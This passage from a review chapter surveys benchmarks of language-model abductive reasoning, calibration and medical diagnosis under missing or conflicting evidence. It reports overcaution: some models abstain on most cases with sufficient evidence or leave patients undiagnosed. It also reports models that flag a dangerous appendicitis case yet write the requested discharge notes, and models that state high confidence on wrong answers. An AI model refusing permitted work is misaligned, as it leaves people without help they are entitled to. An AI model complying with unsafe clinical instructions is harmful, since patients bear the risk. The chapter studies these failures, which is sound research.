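The models do also prefer simple hypotheses. In one experiment on genetic rules, none of the seven models tested found a single valid formula with more than three logical operators. Asking for formulas of a stated complexity raised Grok-4's recovery of the complex ones from zero to 17.2%, but no other model got above 3.4%, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 found fewer formulas overall. Changing the sampling randomness or tripling the number of attempts didn't reliably help. The hypotheses a model misses therefore tend to be the complex ones, so an agent with this bias will be most overconfident where the true cause is complicated.

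*HypoSpace* scores only answers and does not collect probabilities. The problem of omitted hypotheses arises here again, but the omissions have been counted, so we can calculate how they would affect a model's probabilities. Suppose all 160 causal graphs are equally likely. GPT-5 finds about 114 of them. If it divided 100% of its confidence equally among those, it would give each one 0.88% instead of the correct 0.63%, and the true graph would be missing from its list 29% of the time.

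Chen and colleagues also used real data on six yeast genes, where each experiment switches off one or two genes and records whether the cell survives. The number of formulas that fit the data fell as they added experiments. The largest drop came from the experiment that switched off a pair of genes whose joint loss kills the cell. An agent that could predict this drop would know which experiment to run next. On the final set of experiments, GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered every remaining formula, while GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 3.3 proposed none that fit.

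### Answer keys with a single answer

Most tests of abduction have one "gold" answer and mark any other answer wrong, even if it fits the evidence. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a rule that turns 1, 10 and 100 each into 1. The rule might reverse the digits, divide the number by itself, or always return 1. All three fit, but given 12, the first returns 21 and the other two return 1.

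He et al. asked nine language models to write rules, in the form of programs, that would explain between one and four examples from each of 1,500 problems. Of the 50,340 programs they collected, 17,835 fit every example shown. They then tested these on up to four more examples that the models had not seen. Many failed, but some passed every test and still made different predictions from one another. On ACRE, where the task is to predict whether a set of objects will switch a machine on, the programs that passed made an average of about 1.5 different predictions per input. Since the machine can only be on or off, their predictions must have differed on roughly half of the inputs.

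He et al. estimate that scoring against gold answers marks around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong. "Equally plausible" is a generous description, since it means only that a program fits the few examples shown. A rule with an arbitrary exception for the number 37 may fit as well as a rule without one, but nobody would consider them equally probable. The estimate also depends on the number of examples the models saw. With more examples, the programs that fit became less diverse, as one would expect when missing observations are supplied.

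When several rules fit the evidence, a test of confidence reports has to specify whether the agent is rating the claim that its rule is the correct one or the claim that its rule will predict the next four examples, because the two have different probabilities. Suppose five rules fit equally well and are equally likely, and an agent picks one and reports 20% confidence. If the answer key accepts only the correct rule, the agent will be wrong four times out of five. Its accuracy is poor, but its report is perfectly calibrated and no agent could do better. If the tester instead accepts any rule that predicts the next four examples, the agent will be right more often and the same 20% will look underconfident. *GEAR* avoids this issue because it scores only programs, not stated probabilities.

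Relying on a single reference answer also complicates the largest recent comparison of models on such tasks. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, ran eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 27 existing datasets. On ART, a set of very short stories with a gap in the middle, the models chose the right explanation 84.5% of the time on average but wrote an acceptable one only 38.2% of the time. On e-CARE, a set of questions about everyday causes, the figures were 82.8% and 47.5%. Salimi and colleagues conclude that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising one. This is probably true, but another language model marked the written explanations by comparing them with the reference answer, so part of the drop may come from good explanations that differ from it.

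Questions that let models select more than one option from a list give a cleaner result. Accuracy was 10.6 points lower on average than when they had to choose exactly one, and 27.7 points lower for the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B. A model can pick the best option just by ranking them, but it has to judge each one separately to decide how many to select. Reporting that two hypotheses are still open also requires judging each one separately.

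### Evidence that arrives in turns

In AthenaBench, one of the 27 datasets, the model must identify the group behind a series of cyberattacks. Salimi and colleagues split each case into 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, delivered them over four to six turns, and had the model name a group after every turn. In 78.5% of 400 episodes, the model named the same group throughout. Only seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right last one, and two went from right to wrong.

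Most of the answers that never changed were wrong. The models were right at the end in 79 episodes, which means that at most 72 of the 314 unchanging answers were correct. Qwen 3.5 2B changed its answer in 48% of its episodes but never reached the right culprit.

Salimi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which a model settles on an explanation from the first evidence and doesn't update it. The results fit that reading but don't establish it, because the test records only names. If an agent's confidence in its leading suspect falls from 60% to 35% and no rival passes 30%, the agent should keep giving the same name, so an observer who sees only the name will miss a large update. Model ignorance could also explain the results, because a model that never learned a group's habits will not recognise them, however much evidence arrives. Asking for a probability for each suspect after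 every turn would help distinguish these explanations.

The models also had a handicap. For all the multi-turn tests, Salimi and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which doesn't allow it to be switched off. They ran each episode once. The same conditions applied to Cloud-OpsBench, which is close to the server outage in the earlier examples: the model investigates a cloud failure by calling tools and has to name both the type of fault and the faulty component. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, at 10%, and four of the eight models scored zero. These figures probably say little about what an agent with its reasoning switched on would do. (Four of the five datasets in which the model chooses its own questions are medical, a type of test that the next section covers.)

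For the 21 datasets that supply all the evidence at once, Salimi and colleagues asked the models to reason in writing. Another language model marked each step for, among other things, expressed uncertainty, such as hedges, open doubts, and alternatives that the model couldn't choose between. Expressed uncertainty peaked near the middle of the reasoning, where it was more common in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Such reasoning also contained more unresolved contradictions, which appeared from the first steps, before the model had settled on any hypothesis.

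So hedging again gives some information about errors, as it did for the much older models that Dalal and colleagues tested. But *AbductionBench* doesn't measure calibration. A count of hedges doesn't correspond to a particular probability, and the model may simply hedge more on harder questions. Salimi and colleagues checked samples of the marking by hand but didn't measure its overall accuracy.

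A model's final answer can also differ from the one its reasoning supports. In a mystery about a murder in a department store, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly identified Justin Tanner as a likely suspect and then answered "Ed Puckett". Someone reading the reasoning for signs of uncertainty would have been judging the model's confidence in Tanner rather than in the answer it gave.

### Stated probabilities about a hidden piece

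Salimi and colleagues compared 25 published formats for testing abduction and found that only MolQuest, in which a model works out the structure of a molecule, scores the calibration of confidence. A study outside that comparison, Joshi's *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), used Regent Chess, a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. The king is royal at first, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly transfer royal status to any other piece. On every turn, the language model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal, and the software recorded which piece actually was.

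The main subject was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, which played 80 games against a fixed program. It captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and one of them was. Results were similar in two separate batches, with none of 22 royal in one and one of 40 in the other.

Joshi tested other models on far fewer captures:

| Model | Right / captures at 50% or more | 95% interval for the success rate |
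|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 / 62 | 0.3% to 8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 / 14 | 4.0% to 39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, short output limit | 7 / 24 | 14.9% to 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, long output limit | 4 / 10 | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 / 8 | 21.5% to 78.5% |

A calibrated agent would be right at least half the time when it states a confidence of 50% or more. The intervals rule this out for the top three rows but not for the other two.

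The way these events were selected makes the models look worse than they are overall. Only exposed pieces can be captured, and an exposed piece is less likely to be the royal one. On all of Flash-Lite's scored captures, a predictor that assigned equal probability to each enemy piece had a Brier score of 0.0203. The score could be this low only because few captures hit the royal piece. A forecaster can be calibrated over all its statements and still do badly on a subset selected this way.

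But selection doesn't explain everything. The model was given the board position, so it had the information to give an exposed piece a lower probability. Its Brier score on the scored captures was 0.1445, about seven times that of the even spread, and nearly all of the gap came from captures where it had reported high confidence. Joshi also scored every probability the model gave from the eighth half-move on, whether or not a capture followed. This much larger set avoids the selection problem, and Flash-Lite was still worse than the even spread, by 0.059 in one batch and 0.070 in the other.

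The hidden piece was also very hard to find. Once the rules no longer made the answer obvious, no predictor that Joshi tried, including a purpose-built tracker, reliably beat the even spread. This is because a player has to work out both whether the opponent has transferred royal status and which piece received it. When a transfer is known to have just happened, visible features of the position narrow the new royal piece down to three candidates with 83.1% accuracy. But the opponent's timing is close to random, so a player rarely knows whether a transfer has happened. The right report would give a low probability to each of many pieces and explain that the timing is noise and that nothing on the board would settle which piece is royal. Flash-Lite often gave one piece most of the probability instead.

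The model could win without correctly identifying the royal piece. In one game, it assigned a 70% probability to the royal piece being on one square and 20% to another. It then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece was royal, even though it had assigned that square no probability.

The figure of 1 in 62 should not be taken as a fact about language models today. *ConfidenceBench* had already ranked Flash-Lite as the worst calibrated of its fifteen models. A month later, Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, repeated the work with new games, a rebuilt set-up and newer models. The table gives the model's Brier score minus that of the even spread, over all the squares it named, so a positive number means that the model did worse:

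| Model and set-up | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, original set-up | +0.0530 | +0.0329 to +0.0714 |
| Flash-Lite, rebuilt set-up, same day | +0.0101 | −0.0036 to +0.0234 |
| Flash-Lite, rebuilt set-up, larger run | +0.0242 | +0.0108 to +0.0363 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, rebuilt set-up | −0.0131 | −0.0155 to −0.0108 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rebuilt set-up | −0.0136 | −0.0183 to −0.0091 |
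| GPT-5.6, similar set-up | −0.0069 | −0.0106 to −0.0032 |

The original result appeared again under the original set-up. On the same day, with nominally the same model, a rebuilt set-up removed most of the deficit. Joshi made six changes at once, including asking for the move and the probabilities in separate calls and turning on a medium level of reasoning, so nobody can tell which of them reduced the deficit.

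The three newer models did slightly better than the even spread. Only the signs in the table are safe to compare, because each model chose which squares to name. Gemini 3.7 Flash named more than eight per turn and Flash-Lite about 4.5, and naming many squares with small probabilities adds many easy points to the average. On turns when the newer models could have captured the royal piece, they listed its square at least 97.9% of the time but gave it a probability of 50% or more only 16% to 22% of the time. Because the board reveals so little, the low probabilities may reflect good calibration as much as weak inference, and the study doesn't separate the two.

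The follow-up also shows how much the form of the question affects the answer. Joshi first asked Flash-Lite for a probability for every enemy piece, with no "other" category. In the first 25 half-moves, the share of usable replies fell from 90.4% to 24.6%, mostly because the model listed pieces that were no longer there or left out pieces that were. Supplying the list of pieces fixed this, but reordering the list then moved an average of 18 percentage points of probability from some pieces to others. An agent that reports 40% for one hypothesis and 30% for another may reverse that ranking if the tester reorders the list.

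### Checking reports against a known posterior

The chess software records which piece is royal but not the probability a player should have assigned to each piece. A tester who specifies exactly how a hidden state produces evidence can calculate such probabilities with Bayes' rule and compare them with the model's. LifeEval made a similar comparison using life tables, but for random outcomes rather than competing explanations.

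Testers can find errors much faster when they know the correct posterior. Suppose the right answer in the server outage is 70% and an agent says 90%. Its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 + (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.25, while the right answer would score 0.21. A tester who knows the posterior finds the mistake in one outage, but a tester who sees only outcomes needs about 84 outages before the average difference of 0.04 is twice its standard error.

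*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) applies this idea to two language models. It compares the posterior with the number the model prints when asked for its confidence and with the probability the model assigns to each possible reply. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its successive words or word fragments. The printed number, the reply probabilities and the posterior may all differ.

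Reply probabilities also depend on wording. Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, illustrates this with a triage case where the true probability that a patient needs urgent care is 60%:

| Reply | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| "Urgent review" | 38% | 20% |
| "Immediate escalation" | 17% | 35% |
| Both urgent replies together | 55% | 55% |

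The two prompts contain the same evidence, but the more likely of the two urgent replies differs between them. Adding up the probabilities of replies with the same meaning removes the discrepancy. The total is still 55%, not 60%, so the final step is to learn, from cases with known posteriors, how to convert totals into probabilities. Dixon then checks the conversion on cases not used to learn it. This second paper's data include 520 scenarios about the state of financial markets, each with an exact posterior.

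Dixon found that probabilities recovered in this way were better than the printed confidence on both models. They stayed largely stable when the prompt was reworded and moved when the evidence changed. But they also changed with the order of the evidence, which under Bayes' rule should not matter if the content is the same. Joshi's experiment with reordered lists points to the same weakness.

These results are encouraging because they suggest that a model's outputs contain information about the posterior, but the raw reply probabilities were not a reliable guide to it. Converting them requires a supply of cases with known answers, which an agent diagnosing real outages lacks unless its engineers can build a realistic simulator. The method also requires the probabilities of individual words, and a service may return only some of them. Dixon treats the missing ones as unknown instead of zero,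 which gives a range of possible posteriors rather than one number.

More data also can't help if two different posteriors lead the model to the same reply probabilities, because no conversion can then tell them apart. In the outage, for example, a model might give "replace the disk" the same probability whether its posterior was 70% or 95%, and no one could then recover the difference from its replies.

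A tester who knows the evidence model can calculate the posterior, which is 70% in cases A, B and C, and the expected information gain from each unread log or repeated measurement. The tester could therefore ask the agent for the expected gains too and check them in the same way.

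## Diagnosis with missing or conflicting evidence

Diagnosis is a form of abduction, since doctors reason from symptoms back to a disease. Researchers have varied the evidence more carefully in diagnosis than in any other abductive task. They rarely know the exact posterior for a patient, but they can withhold a test result, add a conflicting finding, or remove the correct diagnosis from the options, and then see how a model's confidence and decisions change.

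### Confidence when facts are missing or in conflict

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) generated 45 artificial descriptions of patients with memory problems. The model had to decide between Alzheimer-type decline and depression that was impairing the patient's thinking. The evidence ranged from strong for one diagnosis to strong for the other, and each level came in three versions. The clear version was coherent, the conflicting version included clues for both diagnoses, and the missing version lacked something a doctor would want, such as a relative's account or a memory test.

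The main model was GPT-4.1 nano, a small and fairly old one. It saw each description three times, with the options presented differently, and gave a diagnosis, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a yes or no on whether it needed more information. Its average confidence was:

| Evidence | Clear | Conflicting | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for Alzheimer's | 85.0% | 81.1% | 77.8% |
| Moderate for Alzheimer's | 85.0% | 72.8% | 68.9% |
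| Balanced | 70.0% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| Moderate for depression | 80.6% | 75.6% | 71.1% |
| Strong for depression | 85.0% | 82.8% | 75.0% |

Compared with the clear version, confidence was 9.7 points lower on average when information was missing and 4.5 points lower when it conflicted. Nazzal then adjusted for the net strength of the evidence, which weighs clues for one diagnosis against clues for the other. This reduced the drop to 4.8 points for missing information and to a statistically nonsignificant 0.1 points for conflicting information.

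Nazzal concludes that the model responded appropriately to missing information but not to conflict, but the numbers fit a less critical reading of how it handled conflict. Under Bayes' rule, a clue for depression lowers the probability of Alzheimer's by cancelling some of the evidence for it. Once the net strength of the evidence is fixed, conflict should make no further difference, and on average the model behaved this way. The extra 4.8 points for missing information are harder to justify, because a test that nobody has done is not evidence for either disease.

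Five of the model's seven errors on the 108 trials with a right answer came when the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer's but included signs of depression. In the nine trials of this type, the model was right four times and its average confidence was 72.8%. But those trials came from only three descriptions, so one or two odd cases could account for the result.

A reader could not tell missing from conflicting information by looking at the model's report. The model's average confidence was 70.0% when the evidence was clear but balanced, 70.6% when it was balanced and conflicting, and 71.1% when it moderately favoured depression and something was missing. The yes-or-no answer about needing more information doesn't help, because the model asked for more in every balanced case and every case with missing information. Nazzal acknowledges that this answer mixes up "the case is undecided" and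 "more information would be useful". Naming the options instead of lettering them was enough to lower confidence by 3.2 points, two-thirds of the adjusted effect of missing information.

Four other GPT models took the same test. GPT-5.5 made no errors and stated 78.6% confidence on average, so the cases are too easy to show where newer models' stated confidence is unreliable.

### Three failures behind a wrong diagnosis

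Doctors call it premature closure when someone settles on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. The term describes what the person did, but not why. Suppose a patient has chest pain, and the facts so far make a strained muscle 60% likely and a heart attack 40% likely. An electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, would go a long way towards settling the question. An agent could fail this patient in three ways:

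- *It doesn't notice the gap.* It reports 95% confidence in a strained muscle and sends the patient home.
- *It notices the gap but answers anyway.* It reports 60% and sends the patient home.
- *It misjudges which evidence would help.* It reports 60% and orders a cholesterol test, which would barely change the odds. Then it sends the patient home.

An agent that doesn't notice gaps in the evidence needs better calibration. One that notices them but answers anyway needs a better rule for when to act, and its confidence reports may already be fine. One that orders the wrong test needs better estimates of information gain. An evaluation that records only the final diagnosis scores all three failures as the same error. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs the agent's confidence before it acts and its prediction of what each available test would change.

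### When the right answer is not on the list

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from half of the questions in two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and AfriMed-QA. They told five models to choose the best answer or to abstain if no option was appropriate. They also tried a "safety prompt" that encouraged abstention under uncertainty. The table gives the share of altered questions on which each model still chose an answer:

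| Model | MedQA | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

These questions keep all the information about the patient but leave the correct hypothesis out of the options. This is van Fraassen's "bad lot" problem, in which the best available hypothesis may be false because the true one is not among those considered. The scoring may also be too strict for some answers. If a question asks for the best treatment and that option has been removed, the second best may still be reasonable.

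For every model except Grok 3, the safety prompt cut answers to the altered questions by about 18 points on average, while accuracy on the intact questions fell by only one point. If the models had been unable to tell the two kinds of question apart, extra caution should have affected both similarly. So on close to a fifth of the altered questions, they probably had some sign that no option fitted but answered anyway under the ordinary prompt. Because the test didn't measure confidence, we can't tell whether they noticed the problem in the half or so of altered questions that they still answered under the safety prompt.

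Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, did ask for it. They took 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions, and replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The last column counts wrong answers with stated confidence above 80%, as a share of all questions:

| Model | Abstained | Confidence, intact questions | Confidence, answer removed | Confident errors |
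|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 90.9% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 90.1% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.9% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 90.8% | 97.0% | 82.8% |

When the right answer was missing, GPT-5's confidence fell by almost 12 points, against less than 5 for GPT-4o, and it made fewer than half as many confident errors. A hospital that sent every answer below 80% confidence to a doctor would therefore be safer with GPT-5. Abstentions alone would make GPT-5 look worse, because it abstained half as often as GPT-4o. This suggests that GPT-5 often detected a problem and answered anyway. Its confidence was still far too high, at 69% when it was wrong four times out of five. Llama 3 and Mistral, both small and old, became more confident when the right answer was missing.

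The abstention option also described the problem poorly. The question still contained enough information to determine the answer, and only the correct answer was missing from the list. A model that knew the answer had to choose between a wrong diagnosis and a false statement about the evidence, which may explain some of the low abstention rates.

In a second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the questions and options the same but added warnings, the strongest being that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 80.9% to 79.8%, and no model's fell by more than about four points. The warnings were false, since the clinical content had not changed, and accuracy hardly changed, so a calibrated agent's confidence should hardly change either. The researchers interpret the small drops as a failure to take in uncertainty,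 but I think they show that the models' confidence doesn't depend much on cautious wording, which is a good property, and leave open how the models respond to real gaps in the information.

### When doctors say the evidence is insufficient

A better way to test real gaps is to use cases that doctors have identified as lacking information. Handler and colleagues used 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria that physicians wrote. Some questions lacked context that physicians thought necessary. The five models still gave specific guidance in 73% to 96% of these cases when there was no sign of danger, compared with 5% to 36% when there were signs of an emergency.

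Handler and colleagues infer that models respond to explicit risk but not to missing context. That is plausible, but the models could also be sensibly weighing the possible harm. An agent that notices a gap in a harmless-looking question may still give general advice because it expects little harm, while the same agent would refuse to guess about a possible stroke. In one low-risk case, a patient described recurrent hand tremors and little else. Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes with interim advice, and under the safety prompt it mainly told the patient to see a doctor, but neither reply shows how sure the model was.

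One of the deliberately difficult questions gives clearer evidence of a model noticing a problem and proceeding anyway. It described a five-year-old with fever and textbook signs of appendicitis, then told the model to write notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 pointed out the danger but wrote the notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Across all 191 questions that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers, the models complied with 59% to 91%, and with 51% to 82% under the safety prompt. Better calibration would not have prevented the unsafe discharge notes, because both models that wrote them had already identified the danger.

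Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, built the largest test of this type from 1,048 real notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. They split each note into up to five parts, starting with symptoms at admission, then psychiatric history and examinations. Two psychiatrists judged whether the full note supported a diagnosis and, if so, at which part the evidence became sufficient. A third settled disagreements. Nine models then received the notes whole or one part at a time, and could diagnose, request more information or abstain.

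Most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases in which the psychiatrists considered the evidence insufficient, even when the models could see the whole note and were explicitly allowed to abstain. Gemma 3 27B diagnosed over 90% of these cases. Mistral 3.1 24B did better on them, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases with sufficient evidence. Models that made fewer unjustified diagnoses generally made more unjustified abstentions.

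The same trade-off appeared when the notes arrived in parts. Under a neutral prompt, the vast majority of diagnoses came too early. At the first part, when information was scarcest, GPT-5.4 requested more information in about a quarter of the cases that needed it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in under a tenth. A prompt that encouraged clarification and abstention made early diagnoses much rarer and well-timed ones more common, but the models then failed to diagnose many patients at all. Diagnoses made on time were more accurate than early ones.

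These results look like a change in the threshold for abstaining. If an agent can't tell sufficient evidence from insufficient, a cautious prompt only makes it abstain more on both. On the altered exam questions, the safety prompt reduced bad answers while losing few good ones, probably because a missing option is easier to detect than a sparse psychiatric history. In 10% of cases, the psychiatrists themselves disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient. Presacan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate failures to detect uncertainty from failures to follow the prompt. They also had few cases with insufficient evidence, about 9% of the notes plus some of the disputed ones.

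### Belief as the evidence comes in

Withholding patient information makes models less accurate, so a calibrated agent's confidence should depend on how much it has seen. *MedClarify* (2026) hid one category of information at a time, such as laboratory results or medical history, and diagnostic accuracy fell. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) added information step by step, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 rose roughly linearly.

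Models often don't wait for that improvement. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) gave eleven models 1,035 cases in stages, and over 55% of answers came in the first two turns. Laboratory results in particular prompted early answers, even when the models were told to wait. When models revised an answer, they went from wrong to right up to 10.6 times as often as from right to wrong, so they missed useful corrections by stopping early.

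In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured what models believed at each step. They turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 facts, each with the right diagnosis and nine plausible rivals. After every fact, the model could wait or give a final answer. Three other language models had marked the point at which the facts first ruled out all nine rivals, which was the 21st fact on average. Feng and colleagues kept only cases on which all three agreed. Researchers with medical training checked 200 cases and judged 94% of them accurate.

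To measure a model's beliefs without disturbing the test, Feng and colleagues copied the conversation at each step and read off the probability the model gave to each of the ten option letters. They then looked at cases that a model had diagnosed wrongly and too early. Once the model was given sufficient evidence, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. In those cases, the model had enough medical knowledge but had stopped too soon. In the rest, it would probably have been wrong even with sufficient evidence, which points to model ignorance.

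Feng and colleagues then reran the cases with early answers and blocked any answer until the evidence was sufficient. Four of the nine models show the range:

| Model | Answered too early | Never answered | Accuracy of early answers | Accuracy on the same cases after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 99% | 0% | 10% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37% | 9% | 47% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25% | 37% | 37% | 69% |
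| Kimi K2.6 | 17% | 31% | 46% | 77% |

All nine models gained between 30 and 48 points on these cases. Answering early was a mistake in this test because waiting carried no penalty and the instructions were to wait until only one diagnosis remained. In a clinic, where tests cost money and delay can do harm, a doctor might reasonably treat a patient when 90% sure of the diagnosis.

The belief measurements suggest that the models mostly failed to detect the gap. For the seven models with published figures, the ECE of the reply probabilities was between 0.31 and 0.78. This is far worse than any result in the general tests, though those tests measured stated confidence. Turning on the models' reasoning mode raised the ECE further and made them answer early in at least 94% of cases. The figures can't explain why DeepSeek and Kimi so often kept waiting when the evidence was sufficient. In a separate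 comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 gave no answer in 60% of cases.

Feng and colleagues were better at predicting which final answers were wrong when they used not only the model's confidence but also how inclined it was to answer and how much its beliefs had just moved. The chance of ranking a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one rose from 84.5% to 87.9%. A diagnosis that kept changing with the last few facts deserves less trust than an equally confident one that stayed stable.

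Feng and colleagues also tested conflicting evidence, by inserting a finding that favoured a wrong diagnosis. In one case, an X-ray of a woman's uterus and fallopian tubes showed dye passing into her bowel, which identified an abnormal passage between them. They then added that her cervix was inflamed. Inflammation of the cervix was one of the rival diagnoses, but it can't explain the dye, so the finding should hardly change the diagnosis. Yet for the median model, across 318 such cases, strongly misleading findings placed just after the decisive fact raised belief in the wrong diagnosis by 26 points more than weakly misleading ones did. This is a clearer failure to handle conflict than anything in Nazzal's results, because the earlier evidence had already ruled out the rival diagnosis.

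Reordering the facts before the decisive one also changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases. Much of this came from stopping early, because a model that answers after five facts sees a different five when the order changes. But even when a model reached the decisive fact in both orders and held nearly the same beliefs, the outcome differed, usually in 6% to 21% of cases. In those cases, a confidence report would have been almost identical both times, so it would not have shown that the decision was unstable.

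*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) describes VivaBench, a benchmark in which a model questions and examines a simulated patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, orders tests, and then gives a final diagnosis. The model states its confidence in both diagnoses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the six models tested, raised its mean confidence from 45% to 77% between the provisional and final diagnoses, but its first choice was exactly right in only 17% of cases at the provisional stage and 35% at the final stage. The gap between confidence and accuracy somewhat overstates the model's overconfidence, because exact matching gives no credit for close or acceptable alternatives. When the model could see the full case, its first choice was right 69% of the time.

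Chiu and colleagues also report that models became more confident in the diagnoses they kept, whether or not these were correct, and call this a form of confirmation bias. The average rise was between 5 and 12 points for five models and zero for Grok 3 Mini. Even a careful agent's confidence would be expected to rise somewhat, because it drops the diagnoses that the tests count against and keeps those, including some wrong ones, that the tests failed to rule out. Showing bias would require comparing how confidence changed after supporting results with how it changed after contrary ones.

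### Choosing what to ask

In most of these tests, the evidence arrives on a fixed schedule, so they can't reveal whether a model knows what to look for. VivaBench lets the model choose, as do several medical datasets in *AbductionBench*, but a low score on them could come from any of the three failures. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, tried to isolate the choice of evidence by using only 181 cases that the model diagnosed correctly when it saw everything. (Ling names the main model inconsistently, as GPT-5.5 in one place and DeepSeek V3.2 in another.)

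The model first tried to diagnose each case by requesting one fact at a time. Separately, it read the complete case, without the diagnosis, and ranked the facts by usefulness. It was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests and in 52.5% after twelve, but in 73.5% when given the top three facts from its ranking.

The gap arose partly because many requests produced nothing new. A quarter of them returned a fact the model already had, and another 16% matched nothing in the record, so three requests yielded only 2.1 new facts on average. But when Ling gave the model the same number of facts from the ranking, it was still right in 63% of cases. Letting the model choose from a menu of available tests instead of asking free questions didn't help.

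To check that the missed facts mattered, Ling added them to cases the model had misdiagnosed. Adding the top-ranked fact corrected the diagnosis 39 percentage points more often than adding another fact from the same case. For the third-ranked fact, the difference was only 10 points. So the model could generally use the right evidence when it was given.

This is good evidence that the choice of facts was the bottleneck, but it exaggerates how badly the model chose. The ranking is based on results that the model couldn't see before making each request. Suppose one of ten tests will settle a case, and each is equally likely to be that test. Even the best possible doctor will choose it first only one time in ten, though anyone who has seen the results can name it every time. The fair standard is the expected information gain of each request, which Ling didn't calculate. Repeated requests are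 mistakes by that standard too, because asking for a fact already in the record has an expected gain of zero.

VivaBench seems to support the opposite conclusion. Chiu and colleagues used a language model to sort failed cases by cause, and it attributed 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 to premature closure and only 90 to inadequate tests. But these categories overlap too much for the counts to settle the question. A model that omits heart attack from its possible diagnoses will not order an electrocardiogram, and a classifier could put that case in any of the three categories.

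The failures may also be hard to separate because one causes another. An agent that lacks the information about which finding would separate two diseases can't detect that the finding is missing, and asking it to recheck its work doesn't supply that information. Feng and colleagues built a system that adds two aids to a model. One is a reference work, compiled from other case reports, that lists the findings that distinguish diseases doctors often confuse. The other is a second call to the same model to review each proposed diagnosis and identify any missing information that could change it. With both aids, Qwen3.8 27B answered too early in 15% of 200 cases. Without the reviewer, the figure was 19.5%, and without the reference work it was 47%. Three of the other four models showed the same pattern. The exception, Claude Opus 4.8, answered early less often without the reference work but left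 22% of cases unanswered, up from 8.5%.

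## Separating sources by changing the input and comparing answers

In the medical tests, researchers knew which evidence was missing because they had removed it. Nobody removes evidence on purpose for a deployed agent, but a program can still change the agent's input and compare the answers. It can fill in a detail that the user left out, reword the question, or add an earlier answer to the prompt. Several methods infer the source of uncertainty this way, without asking the model why it is unsure.

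Most of these methods rely on sampling. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so asking it the same question ten times can produce several different answers. The program groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "the Yankees" and "New York Yankees", and computes an entropy from each group's share of the answers, called the semantic entropy. This measures how much the answers vary but not why, so the program also has to change the input.

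### Clarifying the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, introduced a method on which several later ones build:

1. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question, each with a single reading.
2. The agent answers each version ten times.
3. The program pools all the answers and computes their entropy, which is the total uncertainty.
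4. It computes the entropy of the answers to each version separately and averages the results. This average counts as the model's own uncertainty, and the rest of the total counts as ambiguity.

As a formula,

H(all answers) = average H(answers to one version) + I(answer; version)

This is the ensemble formula again, with versions of the question in place of members of the ensemble.

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, give the example of asking who has won the most World Series in baseball, which could mean a team or a player. Suppose the agent answers each version ten times:

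| Team version | Player version | Total (bits) | Ambiguity (bits) | Model uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Yankees | 10 Berra | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
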